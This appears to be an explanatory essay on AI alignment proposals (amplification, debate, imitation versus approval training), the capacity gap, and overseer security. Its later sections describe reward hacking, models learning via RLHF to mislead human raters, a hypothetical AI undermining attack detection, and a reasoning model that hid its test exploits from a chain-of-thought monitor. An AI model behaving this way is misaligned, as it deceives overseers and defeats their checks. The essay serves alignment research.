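Yudkowsky has the same worry because of the group's size. A large enough group could in effect run a genetic algorithm, generating many variations and keeping those its members most approve of. He would expect the results to hack the members, because people with a day to think "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that this would leave the scheme with the problem it started with.

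Restrictions can make approval training safer too, as Saunders pointed out. Automatic checks could throw out any answer outside a class known to be safe. In *debate*, a related method, two copies of a model argue before a human judge. The debaters might have to choose every move from a library that people wrote in advance, or quote directly from a human text. A sceptical judge could quickly reject anything they didn't understand.

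On this view, much of the safety comes from what the system forbids, whichever objective it trains on. Saunders still expected imitation to be safer by default wherever people can divide up a problem and solve it without search, and he would use approval only when that fails. He was concerned about how often it would fail. For example, he wasn't sure how an imitative system could find better ways of dividing up questions than people already use, unless it searched for them.

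These rules all limit what the tree can do. In the extreme case, an HCH whose members are told to answer only simple arithmetic questions is safe but useless. A critic raised this case with Hubinger and argued that calling HCH aligned is meaningless without saying how capable it is.

Hubinger called this a good point and restated his claim. He said that an HCH made of actual people given careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to specify the person rather than a level of capability, because nobody knows what odd arrangements a given level would require. The restated claim is considerably weaker than the original, because it only compares the likelihood of two failures and doesn't settle whether a tree strong enough to compete with other AI systems would be aligned.

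### What the trees could compute

Capability can also be measured more mathematically, using a method from the original work on debate. The method draws on complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. It treats the human as a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The measure of capability is then the set of problems the human could get answered with the help of perfectly trained models.

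*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) defines a proposal as *accessing* a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The human needs to know that the model is optimal but doesn't need to be able to check its answer.

In his catalogue of eleven proposals, from May 2020, Hubinger credited approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling with access to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. He credited debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question earlier copies of its opponent, with the far larger class NEXP, and took this as a sign that debate might be considerably more powerful. That comparison was out of date within two months. His new proofs took both amplification methods to PSPACE, and a follow-up,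 *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), took them further. The revised list includes the following:

| Class | Problems in it | Proposals that access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | plain imitation of a person |
| PSPACE | solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | debate |
| EXP | solvable in exponential time | imitative amplification (weak HCH), approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling |
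| NEXP | solutions checkable in exponential time | debate with cross-examination |
| R | solvable by some program that always finishes | imitative amplification (strong HCH) |

In *weak* HCH, people exchange ordinary text short enough to read. In *strong* HCH, a message can also contain pointers to texts of any length, and people can pass on the pointers without reading the texts.

The EXP proof has the people in the tree simulate a Turing machine that may run for an exponential number of steps. Nobody could write out the whole run, or even the whole tape, but a person can ask what symbol is at one place on the tape after a given step. The answer depends on a few facts about the previous step, so the person asks others for those facts and applies the machine's rules. The others do the same until someone reaches step zero, where the answer is known. The questions stay short because even a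 huge step number takes few digits to write (a million takes seven).

Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling get the same result by using this strategy. The human works out their own answer with the model's help, then rates the trained model's answer by how close it is to theirs, which reproduces the imitative objective. Hubinger doubts that this closeness rating would stop a persuasive model. The proof avoids that difficulty by assuming that the human faithfully carries out any prescribed procedure.

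All three objectives therefore have the same proven power, so the comparison doesn't favor any of them. The results are lower bounds, and any of the methods could be stronger than the table shows.

One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that physical machines can't solve problems outside P, while perfectly trained versions of these methods could, so nobody can build the perfectly trained versions. If so, safety arguments about those versions wouldn't show that any real system is safe. Hubinger agreed that such arguments don't necessarily apply to real models, but replied that this only creates a need for guarantees that hold when training is imperfect.

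Another commenter pointed out that complexity classes describe people poorly. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P. Hubinger himself described the proofs as only "something like analogies" that give some idea of how powerful each proposal is in theory.

In the proof that weak HCH reaches EXP, people operate a Turing machine one symbol at a time, without needing to know what it is for. Hubinger's case for HCH's safety depends on telling them not to do this. The proof therefore gives no lower bound on the power of the tree that he defends as aligned.

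## What happens when the model cannot copy the overseer?

Perfect training assumes that the network can learn whatever behavior best satisfies the objective. In iterated amplification, that assumption must eventually fail, because each round improves the overseer by giving it better assistants, while the model has a fixed number of parameters and a fixed amount of computation for each word it writes. In the locker problem with 64 lockers, the overseer can manage 4 steps, then 8, 16 and 32 in successive rounds. If the network can follow at most 16 slips in a single call, it can't learn to reproduce the overseer's correct 32-step answers, however many of them it trains on. A larger network only postpones the failure, because its copies also make the next overseer stronger.

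This mismatch is the *capacity gap*. A model can also fall short of its overseer for more ordinary reasons. Christiano has mentioned too little training data, training that gets stuck in a poor solution, and practice data that contains nothing like the human's behaviour. He expects AI to become capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk before it can imitate a person exactly.

### Stacking blocks

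In his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials, the person succeeds in about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes 10 seconds. It can also fail almost exactly as the person does.

Anyone training this robot would want it to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never stacks them slowly and fails in one trial in twenty, so the robot matches the demonstrations more often by failing. Christiano claims that by many natural definitions the best imitation is to fail every time. He says this would maximise the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, minimise the KL divergence between them, and make them hardest to tell apart.

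The table compares three policies as a check on these claims. For the last column, we assume the overseer gives 1 for a fast success, 0.9 for a slow one and 0 for a collapse.

| Robot's policy | Same outcome as person | KL(robot‖person) | KL(person‖robot), smoothed | Distinguisher right, shown one trial from each | Distinguisher right, shown a single trial | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
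| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 6.36 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0 |
| Fails 5%, stacks slowly 95% | 0.25% | infinite | 6.51 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 6.71 | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

The claim about doing the same thing is correct. Whether the claim about divergence is correct depends on the direction of the divergence. KL(robot‖person) is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats, if the robot always fails. It becomes infinite if the robot has any chance of succeeding slowly, because the person has zero probability of doing so. Always failing is therefore the only policy with a finite KL(robot‖person).

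The imitative objective uses the other direction, KL(person‖robot). The person usually does something the robot never does, so this divergence is infinite for every policy and can't rank them. But real networks give every output some small probability. If the robot's policy must give each outcome a probability of at least one in a thousand, the divergence becomes finite and is lowest when the robot fails as often as possible. The difference between policies is small, because most of the divergence comes from the fast successes, which the robot can't match under any policy.

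Christiano's claim about telling the robot and the human apart depends on the test. In his game, the distinguisher sees one trial from each and says which is the robot's, and the robot does best by always failing. If the distinguisher instead sees a single trial and must say whose it is, a robot that fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly does as well as one that always fails. Christiano's claim therefore holds for most of these measures, and the robot that always succeeds does not score best on any of them.

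Christiano suggests an easy remedy for the slow arm in the same essay. The person could operate the robot by remote control, so that both have the same body. That doesn't help when the model is limited in what it can learn, and Christiano has said that imitating an amplified agent was the main motivation for the essay.

Suppose the security engineer, with a hundred copies of the model reading logs, can name the one server that an intruder has reached. A model trained by imitation that can't find this server in one pass would learn to name servers about as often as the overseer does, and in the same confident style. A better answer would be that the logs are inconclusive and that four particular servers need checking by hand, but the model wouldn't learn to say this by imitation because the overseer can find the server and so never gives that answer.

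### Scoring near misses

All the imitation measures in the table treat a slow success as no closer to a fast success than a collapsed pile is. One proposed fix is to use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into another, given a size for each kind of change. Suppose replacing a fast success with a slow one counts as 0.1, and replacing a success with a failure, or the reverse, counts as 1. Always failing then gives a distance of 0.95, and always stacking slowly gives 0.145. The policy with the smallest distance, 0.095, stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in the rest, so the robot keeps the person's failure rate.

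This works for blocks because someone can write down the penalties. Nobody has a formula for the distance between two answers to an open-ended question, and asking the overseer to judge that distance would turn imitation into approval training.

Approval training solves the robot's problem directly. Slow stacking gets a good rating even though the person never does it, so training reinforces it whenever the robot tries it. But if the rater only checked for an exact match with what the person did, the robot would always fail again.

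Christiano saw simplicity as the main attraction of a copying agent. It never does anything its user wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes. An agent that can't copy exactly loses this guarantee, and the robot example shows that we wouldn't even want the guarantee in that case. Christiano concluded that it was sensible to fall back on maximising either ratings of actions or a goal inferred from the person's behaviour. He still wanted to repair imitation if possible, since maximisation has its own problems, including the incentive to exploit mistakes in the overseer's ratings.

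### Ought changes course

Wei Dai, summarising an email discussion with Christiano, Saunders and Hubinger, wrote that Christiano moved from imitation to approval because of the capacity gap. Once the overseer can do more than the model can learn to do, matching HCH as closely as possible doesn't give good results without a sophisticated notion of "close".

Ought, a research nonprofit that tested whether people can split up hard questions, made a similar change. Until early 2019 its participants did *factored generation*, breaking a task into parts, handing the parts to others and combining the results. In March 2019 it switched to *factored evaluation*, in which participants break down the task of judging answers. For example, a participant decides whether "dog" or "cat" better answers the question of which nouns a sentence contains, rather than listing the nouns.

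Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for the switch from generation to evaluation, only one of which is the capacity gap. A model that can't reproduce demonstrations exactly needs to know which of its imperfect attempts are better. Evaluation provides this, whereas generation would need a separate measure of how far each attempt is from the demonstration. The other reasons were that experts and trained models can already produce good answers without splitting up the task, that checking an answer is often easier than finding it (as with a Sudoku), and that factored generation needed enormous trees of work for any interesting task.

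One of Ought's machine learning projects shows why a measure of distance matters. Ought trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to copy how people break up estimation questions. To estimate how many cells are in a certain frog, for example, a person might divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time on held-out questions. That figure doesn't distinguish a useless step from a sensible one that the person didn't choose.

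The change didn't produce a working overseer. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between two answers about the content of a music review. Two experts who had read the whole review defended the answers, one honestly and one trying to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question became a new contest for another judge. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, without producing a verdict. In January 2020 Ought reported that participants could identify some invalid arguments by their implausible steps. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, even in arguments of one to five steps, and Ought called the method brittle. By then Ought had ended these experiments and moved on to building Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

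Ought's switch is weak evidence about which signal is better for training, because much of the reasoning concerned what was practical to test with people. Saunders said in the email discussion that the approval version was easier to run human experiments on, but that he leaned towards using imitation wherever possible.

### Teaching to suit the pupil

Wei Dai thought the overseer might adapt to what the model can learn, much as an adult simplifies things for a child. It could raise the difficulty of what it teaches until the model stops learning well, then reduce the difficulty and look for a different improvement that the model can learn. He got no reply on this point.

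Christiano had already worked out a version of this idea in another Arbital essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. It extends the game between imitator and distinguisher, with Arthur as the imitator and a second AI, Eva, as the distinguisher. Hugh, the human, now also tries to pass as Arthur, but he must always complete the task. Arthur knows nothing about the task itself. The game continues until someone is stuck.

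In the block example, the person would start stacking slowly. The person must now finish the pile in every trial, so the robot has to finish it too if it is to pass as the person. It can do this by stacking slowly, and Eva can then no longer tell them apart.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the idea to a video game. The human sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do, though it can score just as highly in other ways. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human. The AI then spends its time chasing stars and scores very few points. If the human inspects Eva's rule and stops collecting stars, Eva has to find another difference, and the process repeats.

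The scheme can teach only tasks in the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur, which are those that both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. More exactly, a task lies outside the intersection if Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing it into a Hugh group and an Arthur group, and neither can succeed by any method in the other's group. The intersection can be much weaker than either party. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, moving lies outside the intersection even though both can move.

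So only some changes to an amplified overseer's method will help. No demonstration can teach the locker model to follow 32 slips in one call if the network can't do it. But the overseer could write down every eighth locker along the way, so the model only has to follow eight slips before writing the next number. The model would then learn a longer procedure that it can carry out.

Christiano liked the scheme because only Hugh's choices are directed at results in the world, while both AIs just play a guessing game. He thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But Hugh has to understand how Eva can tell him from Arthur, so Eva must be transparent, explain her guesses or give detailed feedback. Hugh may also need AI assistants to impersonate Arthur well. Christiano was less sure that repeated rounds would work here than with ordinary approval training. He also suggested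 that researchers already meet their models halfway informally, by choosing tasks that current systems can do and demonstrating methods they can copy.

### How much does an overly strong teacher hurt?

Researchers who distil language models use "capacity gap" more narrowly, for the finding that beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student. Their teachers are ordinary models, without a human or amplification, but the students are trained by imitation, so the results bear on how badly imitation goes wrong when the student cannot copy the teacher.

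The largest controlled study is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Each student learned to match its teacher's next-token probabilities by minimising KL(teacher‖student), the same direction as in the imitative objective. The researchers then measured each student's *cross-entropy* on real text (the average negative log-probability it gives to the actual next token, where lower is better).

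Their formula for the result has the form

student's cross-entropy = teacher's cross-entropy + error in mimicking the teacher

As the teacher improves, the first term falls, but the teacher becomes harder for the student to match. The student improves on balance until a point that depends on how well it could have learned by itself. Past that point, the mimicking error grows faster than the teacher improves, and the student gets worse. The full formula predicts the measured values to within about 1%. A large enough student, with enough data, can match any teacher.

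Busbridge and colleagues also prove that the effect occurs in a simplified setting. Suppose the target consists of four independent parts, each with weight 1, and the squares of the teacher's weights can sum to at most 1. The student can represent only the first part, and copies the teacher's weight for it. A teacher that uses only this part gives it a weight of 1, while a teacher that uses all four gives each a weight of 0.5. Using all four cuts the teacher's error (the square root of the summed squared differences) from 1.73 to 1.00, but raises the student's from 1.73 to 1.80, because the teacher has to lower the weight that the student copies to fit the three parts the student can't represent.

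An amplified overseer doesn't obviously have this weakness. An engineer who gets more assistants can still answer easy questions as well as before, so a model that copies the engineer needn't get worse at them. The weakness would return if the overseer began to answer easy questions in more sophisticated ways, which Wei Dai's simplifying teacher would avoid.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, measured how much students lose. They paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student, trained on 50 billion tokens, with 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. The student learned from a mixture of real text and the teacher's probabilities, and they chose the best mixture for each teacher. The gains below are average relative improvements on 15 benchmarks over the same student trained without a teacher.

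| Teacher's parameters | Teacher trained on 30 billion tokens | Teacher trained on 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | +1.3% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | +1.4% | +4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | +2.6% | +3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | +4.3% | +2.8% |

Extra training improved the largest teacher but made it less useful to this student, though the student still did better with that teacher than with none. Its accuracy without a teacher was about 40%, so the difference between relative gains of 4.3% and 2.8% is only around 0.6 percentage points, which is a much smaller problem than a robot that always fails.

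The two studies partly disagree about what makes a teacher suitable. Busbridge and colleagues found that only the teacher's cross-entropy mattered, not its size or amount of training. Lu and Liu found the same for text like the training data, but smaller teachers with worse cross-entropy sometimes produced students that did better on other text and on benchmarks.

Both studies give the student the teacher's full table of probabilities. An overseer that includes a human can only supply written answers, so distillation from written reasoning is a closer comparison. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) re-examined earlier experiments in which small models learned from the worked solutions of larger ones. Those experiments had compared the students only with one another. Comparing them with the same models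 before distillation showed that most had become worse at mathematics, so the earlier experiments had mainly ranked students by how much distillation had harmed them.

They then ran new tests on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers were much better than the students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks. On 8 of these, the smallest students learned more from the weaker teacher, as expected if there were a capacity gap. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning instead, this pattern appeared on 2 of 10 tasks. The test sets were small, and when the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds each, no capacity-gap pattern held up. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students usually did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more correct examples.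 Its reasoning was not noticeably better to learn from.

The damage was modest for the gaps these researchers tested, but it would probably be larger in iterated amplification, for two reasons. First, Lu and Liu mixed in real text, and Kajitsuka and colleagues discarded every solution with a wrong final answer. Tasks beyond human scale have no body of correct text to mix in and no answer key. Second, the teachers were only moderately stronger than their students, while an overseer with many copies of the model could be stronger by a much larger factor.

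Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Progressive distillation*, which *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) develops further, starts with simpler teachers and moves to stronger ones as the student improves, much as Wei Dai suggested. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) looks for a rule that predicts the best teacher size for a given student size. Iterated amplification already stages its teachers to some extent, because each overseer is only one round ahead of the model. Staging helps the model get closer to its limit but doesn't raise that limit. More computation per answer might raise it, and *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) tests this by letting a student compute for longer without enlarging the underlying network.

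Another method, *on-policy distillation*, has the student write the text and the teacher supply its own probabilities for each next token, so that training covers what the student does. The choice of measure still matters, because developers who use the divergence from student to teacher are again using KL(robot‖person), which gives an infinite penalty to the slow success they want.

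## Which objective most encourages the model to manipulate its overseer?

Approval training lets the block-stacking robot stack slowly because it can reinforce behaviour that the overseer would never produce. That includes answers that are better than the overseer's own and answers that only look better. Approval and reward reinforce both kinds because they measure only the score, while imitation reinforces neither. On incentives alone, then, only approval and reward encourage manipulation. Wei Dai and Christiano hardly disputed this in their online discussions of the scheme. They disagreed about how much it matters, because the overseer may need protection from manipulation whichever objective developers choose.

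### How training finds a flaw in the rater

Dai's argument doesn't need a model that intends to deceive anyone. It goes as follows:

1. Training samples many answers and has the overseer rate each one.
2. Among the possible answers are some that exploit a flaw in the overseer's evaluation, and so get a high rating without being good.
3. If training continues long enough, it samples one of these.
4. The rating is above average, so the update makes that answer more likely.
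5. The model now gives the answer more often, which leads to further updates in its favour, until it gives the answer nearly all the time.

One might hope that a very rare exploit would never get started. In the server example, the overseer rates a sound assessment 0.90 and a persuasive false one 0.95, and the model starts out giving them 70% and 0.1% of the time. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of every answer by e raised to the power of its rating, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds, the ratio of false assessments to sound ones is

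(0.001/0.7) × e^(0.05t)

After about 131 rounds, the model gives the false assessment as often as the sound one. If it had started out giving the false assessment one time in a million, which is a thousand times less often, this would take about 269 rounds, only about twice as long.

This idealised rule rates every possible answer in every round, whereas real training rates only the answers it samples. A one-in-a-million exploit has a 1% chance of appearing in ten thousand samples and a 63% chance in a million. But many exploits work on more than one question. If an overseer gives higher ratings to reports written in a confident tone, the model can learn that tone from thousands of questions.

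Approval and reward differ in how the model can exploit a flaw in its evaluator. Under the approval objective, the model writes the text that the rater reads, so it can show the rater anything it can write. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent in a complex environment may have less freedom, because it has to bring about the events that would trick the reward model. But it has a whole episode in which to do so. In the month-long network audit, an early change to the logging system could affect everything the engineer sees afterwards. Approval and reward are equally exposed to manipulation when the task is a single written answer, but reward is probably worse for long tasks.

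Imitation by log-probability has no equivalent of the fourth step in Dai's argument, so the model gains nothing from an exploit that the overseer never writes. Adversarial imitation loses some of this protection because the distinguisher is a trained rater and may have flaws.

Leike and colleagues described reward gaming as possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling, but cited work on Atari games, gridworlds and simulated motor control in which agents had avoided it. Dai suspected that those agents had lacked the computation to find the exploits, in which case the good results would disappear as training scaled up.

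### Does the overseer have to be secure anyway?

Christiano offered Dai two partial remedies. Developers could keep the model close to an attempted imitation of the overseer, or use something like the meeting-halfway game. He called both tricky. His main reply was that developers have to fix the overseer's vulnerabilities in any case.

He gave two reasons. First, searching through many actions for the one with the highest rating is a good algorithm, and a system that can't use it after training will lose to systems that can. Second, amplification already optimises. Each person in the tree looks for good plans, and the tree multiplies their efforts, so a perfect imitator learns to give whatever answer this search selects.

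Dai answered that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one run by the training algorithm. The overseer knows which situation it is in, so it can decide how many candidates to consider and how to generate them, to avoid the kinds that might trigger a flaw in its judgement. The engineer might compare three options for a routine password check but fifty for an emergency repair, all from a list of repairs that other engineers have used before. With a training algorithm, the designer has to set the limits of the search in advance, and the same limits apply to every question.

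The two searches also differ in scale. An overseer might consider ten candidate answers to a question, whereas a training run that samples a hundred answers to each of a million questions rates a hundred million. The run also carries whatever worked on one question over to the next.

The strength of Christiano's reply depends on how much searching an overseer has to do to be competitive. Imitation avoids most of the danger if small searches are enough, but if the overseer has to compare thousands of candidates on every hard question, imitation trains the model to copy the results of a search nearly as risky as the one it was supposed to replace.

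Saunders hoped to make the overseer robust in two ways. The overseer could spend more effort on each evaluation as training takes more samples, so that its scrutiny increases with the amount of search. It could also reject anything doubtful, although it would then turn down many good answers. In the server example, that would mean giving a low rating to every assessment it can't verify, including some sound ones. He thought someone still had to make both ideas work.

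### Security amplification

Christiano told Dai that he mostly hoped to solve the problem by *security amplification*, which means combining many people or agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. An attack here is a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project.

Adding more copies of the same person doesn't protect the overseer from manipulation, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all. Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* contrasts such attacks with random failures, which extra copies do protect against. If a person behaves destructively on one day in a million, two members of a large group are very unlikely to do so at once, so the others can outvote the one who fails.

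Christiano instead proposes ensuring that nobody ever reads anything complex enough to be an attack. The group breaks each question into simpler pieces until they can't be broken down further. If the simplest attack on a person is more complex than these basic questions, each person sees only safe messages, and the group can handle inputs that would have corrupted any one member. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

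This needs a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines a person picking questions at random by any method that isn't actively malicious, and writes µ(Q) for the probability of picking question Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so a question that people would rarely hit on counts as complex. Half the time, the person picks a random question and then takes a random subquestion that comes up in answering it. If each question has N subquestions, the probability of picking a particular subquestion Q′ satisfies

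µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum runs over all the questions Qᵢ that lead to Q′. With N = 16, the subquestion is simpler than the original question as long as the original accounts for no more than 1/32 of that sum. In other words, the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about where it came from. "When did this happen?" can arise from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu, so it reveals little about either. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected that someone would find a better one.

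Christiano also estimated how simple an attack on a careful, well-briefed person could be. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, which puts the simplest attack between about 27 and 100 bits. Ten people each generating a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million in a working year. He guessed that choosing questions carefully would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would make it feasible to test the lower figure with the equivalent of 100 million random questions.

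Those figures look less reassuring for approval training. A run in which the overseer rates 10⁸ answers has already tested it on that many inputs, and the later ones are far from random, because earlier updates have shifted the model towards whatever gets high ratings. A red team's failure to find an attack among 10⁸ random questions is therefore little evidence that the overseer can withstand a model trained against it.

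### What a secure overseer loses

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, by Saunders, calls an overseer restricted in this way a *low-bandwidth overseer*. This overseer can read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether they are the original question or replies from its assistants. It can pass longer material to other copies without looking at it. A set of 10⁸ inputs is as large as the set of two-word strings from a 10,000-word vocabulary, though the inputs could be any short messages.

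However, some human abilities are lost when a task is broken into parts. Christiano uses an example from Dai, in which someone has learned to translate French from many examples and can't explain how they do it. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, translation quality falls. After enough rounds of amplification, the system may retain no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only that the user consult a dictionary.

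Christiano accepted this loss. He thought the system could recover such knowledge by learning to use outside sources, including human experts, although it would have to weigh the benefit of each source against the risk of reading it. A more important uncertainty is that nobody has shown that this "impoverished overseer" remains *universal*, meaning that enough copies of it can still reason about anything. If it does, a giant table of human replies to simple questions, consulted enough times, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour.

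Dai saw a more serious possible loss in people's sense of what it means to be helpful and to keep the user in control, which Christiano's approach relies on. If people learned this from a lifetime of experience, as the translator learned French, breaking tasks into tiny pieces might destroy it too, leaving an overseer that is harder to manipulate but worse at recognising manipulation.

Christiano said that security amplification removes only vulnerabilities that came from the human. It doesn't address vulnerabilities that training introduces, or limits on what the model can learn. Dai added that dividing up a task is like programming, and that a mistake in the instructions could create a new flaw that no individual is responsible for. An approval-maximiser would benefit from any of these flaws.

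### Knowing what the model knows

An overseer can also misjudge an action without being misled, if the model knows something relevant that the overseer doesn't. Christiano uses the term *informed oversight* for the problem of working out everything the model knows about how good a proposed action is.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem for a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output y, and B gives it a reward B(y). B cares about U(y), the output's real value. From A's point of view, maximising the reward is equivalent to maximising the value if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict B's mistakes. For example, a model gains nothing from errors that randomly make the engineer's ratings 0.2 too high or too low. But if it can tell that the engineer overrates any report that omits the backup servers,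 it gains by omitting them.

Dai asked how the model could know more than an overseer that sees everything the model sees and has more computation. Christiano answered that training adjusts the model's parameters over a huge amount of data, and the model may pick up patterns that the overseer's explicit reasoning misses. The overseer can look at the same data but may not find the same patterns.

He illustrated the danger with network defence. Someone rewards an AI whenever no attack appears to have taken place. The AI searches for actions that will lead the person to that conclusion, such as undermining the means of detecting attacks. Watching the raw data the AI sends across the network wouldn't help, because a harmful sequence of bits can look like any other.

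The first of several fixes Dai suggested was to give low ratings to any action the overseer doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and under this rule the model would never learn to take them. A later, stronger overseer might understand those actions, but by then the model would also be stronger and would have found others that the overseer didn't understand. Christiano also doubted that the rule was clear enough to apply, because every action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

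Dai's second suggestion was to have the model explain its actions. Christiano objected that the overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and a model seeking approval has no incentive to provide that explanation. A model also learns some complicated regularities that a short explanation can't convey.

If the overseer instead relies on an action's record of success, a defence that misleads the detector will also appear to have worked. Dai pointed out that people can make this mistake without any AI, by trying several defences and repeating one that happened to mislead their detector. But a person would have to be unlucky, whereas a training algorithm tries many actions and reinforces the ones that look successful.

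An overseer that works out a decision for itself usually understands why the decision is good, unless it got lucky or ran a very powerful search. Christiano therefore agreed that supervised learning on the overseer's own decisions would need informed oversight only to check that the trained model wasn't pursuing some other goal. Approval training also needs informed oversight to make the objective right. Christiano still wanted to use reinforcement learning in order to be competitive, and Saunders thought that finding an action the overseer approves of might take much less computation than imitating the overseer.

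The overseer needs only the knowledge contained in the model, not an understanding of its every detail. Christiano's example is linear regression, which probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though running it is far easier than choosing the coefficients by hand.

### Paying for explanations, and punishing what gets caught

Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines two ways of changing the reward itself. One, which Christiano had raised, adds a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's rating. Saunders notes that the model still loses reward whenever a good explanation would lower the rating of its action.

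In the server example, the false assessment scores 0.95 without an explanation, and the sound one scores 0.90 plus the bonus for its explanation. Any bonus above 0.05 therefore makes the sound assessment score higher. But this assumes that the measure of informativeness distinguishes a real explanation from a fluent and misleading one. If it doesn't, a false assessment with a misleading explanation also gets the bonus and still scores 0.05 higher.

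Saunders's other proposal, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, needs only a method that detects forbidden actions some of the time. When the method detects one, the model gets a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, so any action the model identifies as forbidden has a negative expected reward. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that less certain punishments should be larger.

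With a 1% chance of detecting the false assessment, the penalty has to exceed about 94 on a scale where the best ordinary rating is 1. At 0.1%, it has to exceed about 949. Penalties this large and rare would make training very noisy, and false alarms would discourage sound assessments. If the detector wrongly flagged one sound assessment in a thousand, a penalty of 94 would lower their expected rating from 0.90 to about 0.81. The penalty also doesn't deter exploits that the detector never catches.

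### What happens as the score goes up

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) provides the standard measurement of what happens when a model trains against an imperfect rater. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the ratings instead. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained to predict its preferences. The researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

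The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. To describe the curves, the researchers defined d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. When they sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true gain closely followed

d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d)

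where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better results, which suggests that a better rater delays the decline.

The starting model had already been trained on human demonstrations, so this study compares imitation and reward on the same task. A moderate amount of optimisation produced better answers than imitation alone, but further optimisation reversed part of that gain. However, the study measured only errors in copying a rater. The large model's ratings defined which answers were good, so no answer could mislead it into a wrong rating.

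*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can train models to fool people. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. The researchers compared answers from before and after RLHF.

Training made the models better at convincing the participants but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The models learned to argue more persuasively for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that were harder to check. Nobody had asked them to mislead the participants, so the result supports Dai's view that ordinary training is enough to produce manipulation. However,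 the participants were unaided and short of time, and an overseer with many assistants would catch more errors. That overseer would also face a stronger model, and we can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger.

### Keeping graders away from the model's reasoning

To achieve informed oversight, the overseer could try reading the model's thoughts, but *Informed oversight* objects that this would require understanding how the model's mind works. Current language models seem to make this easier, because many write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer.

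Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). During training on programming tasks, a reasoning model learned shortcuts that passed the tests without solving the problems. A weaker model monitoring it caught 95% of these cases when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions.

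The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this pressure helped, but with more of it, the model kept exploiting the tests and stopped mentioning this in its reasoning, so the monitor missed most cases. A chain of thought is therefore useful evidence of what a model knows only if training doesn't reward the model for how its reasoning looks.

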